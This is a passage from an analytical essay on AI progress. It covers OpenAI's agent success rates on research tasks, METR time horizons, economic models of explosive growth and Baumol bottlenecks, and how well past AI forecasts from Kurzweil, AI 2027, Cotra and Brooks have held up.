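| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
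| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

This variation makes the overall trend hard to interpret. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for the systems that run models, agents would succeed at about 36% of them. If researchers then switched to an even split, the rate would rise to 52% even though the agents were no better than before. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

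Researchers use the agents heavily. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the median researcher used over $600 worth a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October the median was $2,400 a day, or almost $900,000 a year, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. The average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

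These measurements show how much work the agents do and how much people value them, but not how much faster the models improve. OpenAI itself cautions that more research activity is not proof of faster scientific progress, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's one measure of results shows much less acceleration than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods overlap and the two indexes may differ, so the true acceleration could be somewhat larger. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident, which may have slowed its progress. Even so, OpenAI's result is evidence against treating Anthropic's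 1.9 as typical of the industry, because OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faults in the agents' tools. Extending METR's benchmark trend with Epoch's index gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his estimates. The task length in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 100 times too high.

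Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the code might need only a tenth as long. Naam accepts this but replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. If we allow the full factor of ten, a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google. At one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be six or seven months behind the benchmark. Ten is the top of METR's range, so the real delay is probably longer, but the difference in timing makes the gap much less surprising.

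The size of the gap also matters less than whether real work is catching up. Naam notes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take roughly two years at the current rate. But he argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published success rates suggest that the answer depends on the choice of an 80% success threshold. If we fit a simple curve to the two length bands, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's benchmark. On the same curve, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month and extends them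 to much shorter tasks, but it fits what Narayanan found about reliability. Agents can now sometimes do much longer tasks, but they still fail fairly often at short ones.

The success rate an agent needs depends on who checks its work. A researcher who can quickly see that a result is wrong can run the agent again, so a 50% success rate is very useful. A laboratory that wants agents to do long projects without supervision needs a much higher rate, because errors in early steps spoil the later ones. Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Google are not close to running without their researchers, but weaker evidence against the claim that agents already speed those researchers up.

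Changes in the tasks are a problem for Naam too. If researchers give the models harder work as they improve, success rates at each task length will rise slowly even when the models improve quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between real work and METR's original tasks. Giving each new model the same set of real research tasks would help to settle this.

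### Whether success in mathematics carries over to research judgment

Many questions in AI research have no answer that a computer can check. A researcher may not learn for months whether they chose a good direction.

METR tried to test this kind of judgment in its November update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at judging the arguments. But the best designs, from models such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", whereas the best designs a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Both results on test design can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being useful in practice. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks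 to remain hard to establish, partly because somebody has to judge every answer.

The best evidence for the other side comes from mathematics. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, to write their proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the first version had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

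Both problems are on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of Millennium Prize problems. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so neither result can have official recognition yet. A Lean proof is still very strong evidence. Once the computer has accepted it, people mainly need to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, which is much easier than checking millions of lines of argument.

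If Dwarkesh Patel is right that AI research resembles mathematics, the recent proofs are a preview of what will happen to machine learning. They make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. But the Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement to prove, and mathematicians have agreed for more than a century that it matters, whereas an AI researcher has to decide what is worth trying. And because Alpoge had a part in the proof, it doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone.

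The persistence that Patel credits for AI's success is also much cheaper in mathematics than in AI research. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. If a computer can check each idea for a dollar, finding a good one costs about $1,000 on average. If each idea needs a $10,000 training run, it costs about $10 million. An AI with good research judgment could avoid most of the failures by predicting which ideas will work, but whether AI has that judgment is in dispute.

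METR tested models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to make training faster. The contest involves real AI research, but it is closer to mathematics than most such research because experiments are cheap and the score is clear. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. The models achieved little even under these conditions, though they are older than the systems behind the autumn's proofs.

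OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae.

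These are recollections from a small number of people, who may give themselves too much credit or be too impressed by a new tool. The difference between the teams still fits a weaker version of Patel's argument. Pre-training has an unusually clear score, how well the model predicts text, so it resembles mathematics more than safety monitoring does. AI may therefore start to contribute original ideas in parts of research with clear scores, while people still do most of the work of deciding whether the resulting models are safe.

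## Whether capable AI would transform the economy quickly

AI could take over the research at a company like Anthropic while the wider economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Many economists expect something close to this, including some who think AI will improve very quickly.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors, surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the main results. The economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but growth much like today's. Even assuming extremely rapid progress by 2030, they forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025. But they also forecast about 10 million fewer jobs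 and that the richest 10% would own 80% of all wealth.

Dario Amodei, by contrast, has predicted US growth of 10–15% a year, according to The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports published forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Over ten years, the lowest forecast would make an economy about 1% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the highest would make it roughly 13 times as large.

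This gap arises partly because forecasters imagine different technologies. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, but he is not describing machines that can do every job. The rest comes from disagreement about how much the remaining slow work would hold back everything else.

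### The case for explosive growth

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether it could grow by 30% a year and double every two or three years. He calls this "explosive growth".

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) points out that economic growth accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. This loop broke when families grew richer and began to have fewer children. If AI can do people's work, the loop could start again, because a company can use its income to buy more AI workers.

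Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, express this as a formula. Once machines do all the work,

output = *A* × *K*^*b*

where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of machines, including those that run AI workers. If *b* is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Growth accelerates if *r* + *b* is greater than 1, where *r* again measures the returns to research, this time for the economy as a whole. The best estimate of that *r* is 0.32, so *b* needs to be only a little above 0.68.

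Suppose *b* is 1. Doubling both the machines and the research effort eventually multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. That pays for 2.5 times as many machines and researchers, which raise output further. A software explosion needs an *r* above 1 because only the software improves. Here the number of machines grows too, so much lower returns to research are enough for an explosion.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't require any new technology. If labour earns 70% of income and AI workers can replace people, the economy grows by more than 30% a year as long as

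cost of an AI worker ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate that the chips and electricity for an AI as efficient as the human brain would cost about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. At $50,000 per AI worker, the economy would have to save 46%. The estimate leaves out robot bodies, so it is probably too low for any job that needs hands.

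Explosive growth could also be brief. If automation eventually makes the economy ten times as large, growth will average at least 30% a year as long as the change takes less than about nine years. Growth might then slow.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson gave it 30% this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI exists. Both estimates are for the century, not the next decade. The argument for explosive growth is strong if AI can do practically all work, since most standard growth models then produce it. The argument applies much less to AI that can do most work but not nearly all of it.

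### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' wages rise anyway, because musicians could otherwise take jobs in industries that have become more productive. Services that don't become more productive therefore get more expensive and take up a growing share of spending, an effect called *Baumol's cost disease*.

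When half of a process becomes infinitely fast and the other half doesn't change, output can at most double. A hypothetical society has 100 workers. Half make goods, half look after children, and the society always wants the two in the same proportion. Machines then raise the goods workers' productivity tenfold. Nine workers can now make all the goods while 91 look after children, and the society has 82% more of both. If the goods workers become a hundred times as productive, the gain is 98%, and if they become infinitely productive, it is 100%.

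The next table extends this sum to other shares of the work and assumes that the whole change takes 20 years.

| Share of work that becomes infinitely fast | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% |

Slow tasks are a very good reason to doubt explosive growth while AI does half of all work, but a poor one once it does 99%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do the last tenth of the work.

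The growth economist Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. He still expects it to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

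In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Improving machines only at the tasks they already did would have added little, because the tasks people still did would have limited growth.

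In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last of the weak links.

These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated in which year, which they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation arrives too late even in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, where growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30% by then.

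The results also depend on how easily one task can make up for another. Jones and Tonetti assume that no amount of one task can replace another. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which slow tasks can't hold back the rest, so automating only 13% of tasks is enough to cause explosive growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the divide between the two groups to this question. The economists have the stronger case for the near future, since there are many historical examples of slow tasks holding back fast ones, though all of them involve machines that could do only some of the work.

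Some work might stay slow however capable machines become. Alex Imas told Dwarkesh Patel in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that people will still pay for services in which a human's involvement is part of the value. Ballet is an example. If people spend most of their income on such services, growth in everything else will add less and less to overall economic growth.

A modest gain in output can raise annual growth substantially if it comes quickly. The Korea Times column calls Amodei's forecast an illusion and argues that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only 20%, because those sectors make up about a fifth of the economy. That gain would hardly be noticeable if spread over 40 years, but over ten years it would add 1.8 points a year and nearly double US growth. In *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?*, Wolfers says economists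 would be thrilled if growth rose from 2% to 3%.

Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because breaking any one link breaks the whole chain. An AI that is superhuman only at software couldn't run an economy, but a criminal might use it to attack banks.

### Experiments, regulation and delay

Clinical trials and drug approval, the obstacles that Narayanan and Cowen point to, might only postpone growth or might limit it.

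Suppose every new drug needs ten years of trials and AI suddenly finds ten times as many promising drugs. Patients would see no change for ten years, and then ten times as many drugs would arrive every year, if enough patients and doctors could take part in ten times as many trials. The ten years are a delay, while a shortage of trial patients would be a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years between investing in AI workers and putting them to work lowered the growth rate only slightly.

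Regulation could do more, because a government can forbid AI from practising medicine or law indefinitely, and those jobs would then remain weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might prevent explosive growth, but they think this would require lasting cooperation between countries, because any country that allowed more automation would pull ahead. But governments could slow growth for ten years without cooperating, and that would matter a lot to someone who expects a transformation by 2030.

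### Quiggin's knife-edge

The economist John Quiggin approached the problem from the demand side in a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. He republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it already contained the analysis economists were now looking for.

Computing gets cheaper every year, and *Singularity draft review* (2005) argues that the effect on growth depends on what people do with the savings. If they used computers for much the same things as before, at almost no cost, computing would shrink as a share of the economy and its progress would hardly affect total growth. If they used computers for more and more kinds of work, a growing part of the economy would improve as fast as computers do. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% a year around 1990 for anything that engineers could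 make digital.

Which of these happens depends on the *elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it if the elasticity is above one and less if it is below one. The table starts from spending of 100 and halves the price ten times, which takes 20 years if the price halves every two years.

| Elasticity of demand | Spending after one halving | Spending after ten halvings |
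|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 93 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 107 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 3,200 |

Quiggin called this a "knife-edge" because growth stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one. But an elasticity slightly above one need not transform the economy quickly. At 1.1, computing's share of the economy would rise from 4% to 8% in 20 years, which is too slow to be a singularity.

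In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be slightly above one and wouldn't rule out unprecedented growth. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (29 November 2026), he writes that the elasticity has stayed so close to one for decades that computing's share of the economy has been broadly constant. He now finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, but adds that nobody can tell for sure.

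Recent spending on AI is evidence for a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model of a given quality has fallen about 50-fold a year. But OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Customers were also buying better models, though, and many were trying AI for the first time, so this doesn't show how they would respond to a lower price alone.

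Cheap products also make growth harder to measure. Statisticians weight each product by its price, so a product that becomes nearly free soon counts for almost nothing. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that if we knew how fast GDP would grow in two possible futures, we should often hope for the one with slower growth. AI could therefore change people's lives enormously without ever producing 30% growth in the official figures.

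### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize, looked for signs of a coming economic singularity, by which he meant growth of more than 20% a year, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). A journal published the paper in 2021.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar technology. If information capital can easily replace labour, it earns a rising share of income. Computers that help produce better computers then make up more and more of the economy, and growth accelerates without limit. This can take a long time. In one simulation, where capital improved by 10% a year and could replace labour fairly easily, growth took about 70 years to reach extreme rates.

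The model suggests what the data should look like beforehand, and Nordhaus checked six signs in US figures.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No. It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
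| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but it is more than a century from dominating |
| Hidden gains from computers appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No |

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Nobody appears to have rerun all six tests with data from the AI boom. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* comes closest, with a check of Kurzweil's economic claims. US growth stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024 and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic.

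The tests provide good evidence against the claim that an economic singularity has already begun. They are much weaker as forecasts, because their dates come from extending slow trends in a straight line. Nordhaus himself explained why a singularity might not follow such trends. When an aircraft goes from two pilots to one, output per pilot doubles, but when it goes from one to none, output per pilot becomes infinite. Past data on machines that helped pilots are therefore of little use in predicting the effect of replacing them.

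### Adoption, profits and jobs in 2026

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months in a Census Bureau survey that asked the same question each time, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in about four and a half years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will get there in under three. Either would be quick compared with the adoption of electricity, but the share of firms using AI doesn't show how much of their work AI does.

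Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit has stayed at 37%. Sceptics can reasonably ask where the benefits are. Competition may be part of the answer, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, prices fall and customers receive most of the gain.

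The clearest evidence of weak links comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If writing code made up about 36% of the work, doing it 2.8 times as fast would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast, matching these figures. That share is close to Narayanan's estimate of a third. The calculation is rough, because more code isn't the same as faster coding, but it suggests that a single bottleneck could account for the gap.

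AI's effect on jobs is also uneven. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find no widespread displacement, but they find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*).

Official figures show no break from the usual rate of economic growth. The US economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, and the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of less than 2% a year for the next decade, according to Faster, Please! But an early effect of AI would be hard to detect in growth figures. If AI made a fifth of the economy 10% more productive over three years, total output would rise by 2%, or less than 0.7 percentage points a year. Growth often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

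### Why slow adoption may not stay slow

Smooth progress in AI could still bring sudden jumps in productivity, because firms adopt a tool once it is good enough to pay for itself. Noah Smith supports this in his newsletter, Noahpinion, with research on factories' adoption of electricity and manufacturers' adoption of computer-controlled machines. The research found that the productivity gains in both cases came quickly and were soon over.

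Suppose a firm pays a person $20 to do a task. An AI agent does it for $1, but each failure costs the firm $100. If the agent fails 25% of the time, using it costs $26 per task on average, so the firm keeps the person. If the failure rate drops to 15%, the average cost falls to $16 and the firm switches. A small improvement in the agent could therefore take its share of this work from almost nothing to almost all of it.

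This weakens any argument that AI will spread slowly because it has spread slowly so far. The firm's accounts just before the switch would have shown no sign of it. We would expect flat profits and modest adoption in 2026 whether AI is a year away from being reliable enough for most work or will never get there. The failure rate would be more informative than the adoption rate, so the slow improvement in reliability at OpenAI is a bigger problem for people who expect a sudden change than anything in the Census survey.

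The threshold argument is also limited because industries will switch at different times, since failures do far more harm in a hospital than in a call centre. Even if each industry changes in a year or two, the whole economy could take decades, as it did with electricity. It would change quickly only if AI passed the threshold for most kinds of work at about the same time. An intelligence explosion could carry AI past all the thresholds within a year or two, though firms would still need time to reorganise and to buy robots for physical work.

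## How far past forecasts deserve trust

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will pass all those thresholds within a year or two, but many older forecasts can now be checked. People who expected human-level AI soon have mostly named dates that were too early. Doubters, at least since 2021, have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Neither group has much of a track record in predicting how quickly AI changes society.

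It also matters who did the grading. Forecasters on both sides have marked their own work and given themselves good marks.

### Dates that came too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous AI predictions and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

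Vinge gave himself more room. His window of 2005 to 2030 still has four years to run, so nobody can mark it yet.

Kurzweil's record is the most disputed. He has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, so that a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's, and that the singularity will come in 2045. He argues that his earlier success is a reason to trust these dates. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to grade predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book, and they judged fewer than half to be true. Volunteers who graded his predictions for 2019 found more than half clearly false.

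How accurate past forecasts look depends heavily on how strictly the grader reads them. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. The software existed by then, but most people still typed. The prediction was wrong as worded, though someone grading only whether the technology existed would be generous.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested two old jokes about AI forecasts against 95 dated predictions made since 1950. One is that human-level AI is always about twenty years off. The other, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that forecasters expect it just before their own deaths, in time for the technology to save them.

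Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's lifespan could be estimated, only 12, or 22%, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the sixty years around their deaths, about 18% would have landed in that range, so the hope of being saved explains very little about the dates they chose.

The joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away fit the predictions better, since 34 of the 95 placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. Vinge and Kurzweil both fit this pattern. The middle of Vinge's window was 24 years away when he wrote, and so was 2029 when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. But Kurzweil has kept his date, which is now three years away.

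The paper also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this was due to a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as "expert" recorded how a person reached a prediction, not who the person was. Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession and found that 54% of those from AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The samples are small, but people who choose to work on AGI seem to tend to be more optimistic about it.

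Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Every prediction whose date had passed had to count as a failure, because nobody had built human-level AI. A prediction made in 1970 that it would arrive in 2040 could not have failed yet. The failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they don't show that today's dates are also too early.

Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument for caution, which is that people are fairly good at predicting how long a lot of hard work will take but bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for so long that a proof didn't seem close. Fourteen years later, a mathematician and Claude proved it. If human-level AI still needs a new idea, extending a trend won't predict when it will arrive, but nobody can be confident that the idea is decades away either.

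### What doubters underestimated

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
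|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove much, because things with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But both groups erred in the same direction on all four questions, and the superforecasters erred by more. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

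Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend, so even those with good general records could easily be surprised by AI. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its regular panel seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about the panel's median date for AGI.

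Other doubters made claims that are harder to grade. Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Williams links to it as an example of the confident prediction that responsible sceptics avoid. Marcus can point out that language models still make things up, which was part of his complaint. But most readers would take a "wall" to mean that progress was about to stop, and it didn't. If he had named a test score that deep learning would not reach by 2025, anyone could have checked the prediction.

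### Kokotajlo, AI 2027 and Cotra

Some people who expect rapid progress have made much better forecasts than Simon and Minsky. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams reports that it has held up surprisingly well. But one success could be luck, and people remember the scenario because it succeeded. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it was famous before anybody knew how accurate it would be.

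*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario sets in 2027, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, which the project considers less informative. By August 2026 the project put the pace at 70–90%, and in November it concluded that the world had moved ahead of the scenario.

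AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The race between companies was also closer, with a lead of zero to two months rather than three to nine.

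Even careful graders have some freedom in how they score a forecast. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace that the forecasters' model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error. The forecast scored lowest on how much AI speeds up research. A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, explains that this was mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

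The scenario correctly predicted most of the qualitative developments of 2025 but forecast about one and a half times the real pace, which is impressive for such a detailed forecast. But 2025 was the easy part to predict, and none of the graded predictions was about AI taking over research or about superintelligence.

More forecasts of this kind come due soon. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at only about 6%.

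Even people who take fast AI progress seriously have sometimes underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at year's end, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. In March she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

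That correction may have been too large. The figure reported after METR's November update was roughly 40 hours, or one working week. That is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

### Brooks's seven errors and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI for fifty years, has the most thorough public record of any doubter. Brooks (2017) lists seven errors that people make when predicting AI. They overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, as Amara's law describes. They imagine future AI as magic without limits, so no claim about it can be disproved. They see a machine perform one task and assume it can do everything a person with that skill could do. They use "suitcase words" such as "learn", which have many meanings, and assume all of them apply to the machine.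 They expect exponential growth to continue. They picture superhuman AI arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged. And they expect factories to adopt new machines as quickly as websites adopt new code.

His best example of an exponential trend that ended is the iPod. The memory of a $400 model doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Extending that trend would give 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once a device could hold a person's whole music collection, customers stopped asking for more.

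The list is still useful, but Brooks made a mistake of his own in the same essay. He pointed out that programs that could label a photo "people playing Frisbee" couldn't tell whether a person can eat a Frisbee, and that no program understood a page of code as well as a student did after a month of classes. Both claims were fair in 2017 but are now out of date. He was right that one performance doesn't show general competence, but what machines can't do yet is also a poor guide to how long they will take to learn it.

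On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, which he has promised to grade every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up pretty well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He had also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit that description, though he admits he had no idea what it would be.

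Many of these predictions take the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. "Not before 2028" is correct whether the thing happens in 2029 or never. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived, but not as promised. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks objects that remote staff give the cars instructions and that gig workers close doors passengers leave open. He has a point, but most passengers would probably say the prediction had failed. "Hemming and hawing" gives him much the same freedom in grading himself as "essentially correct" gave Kurzweil.

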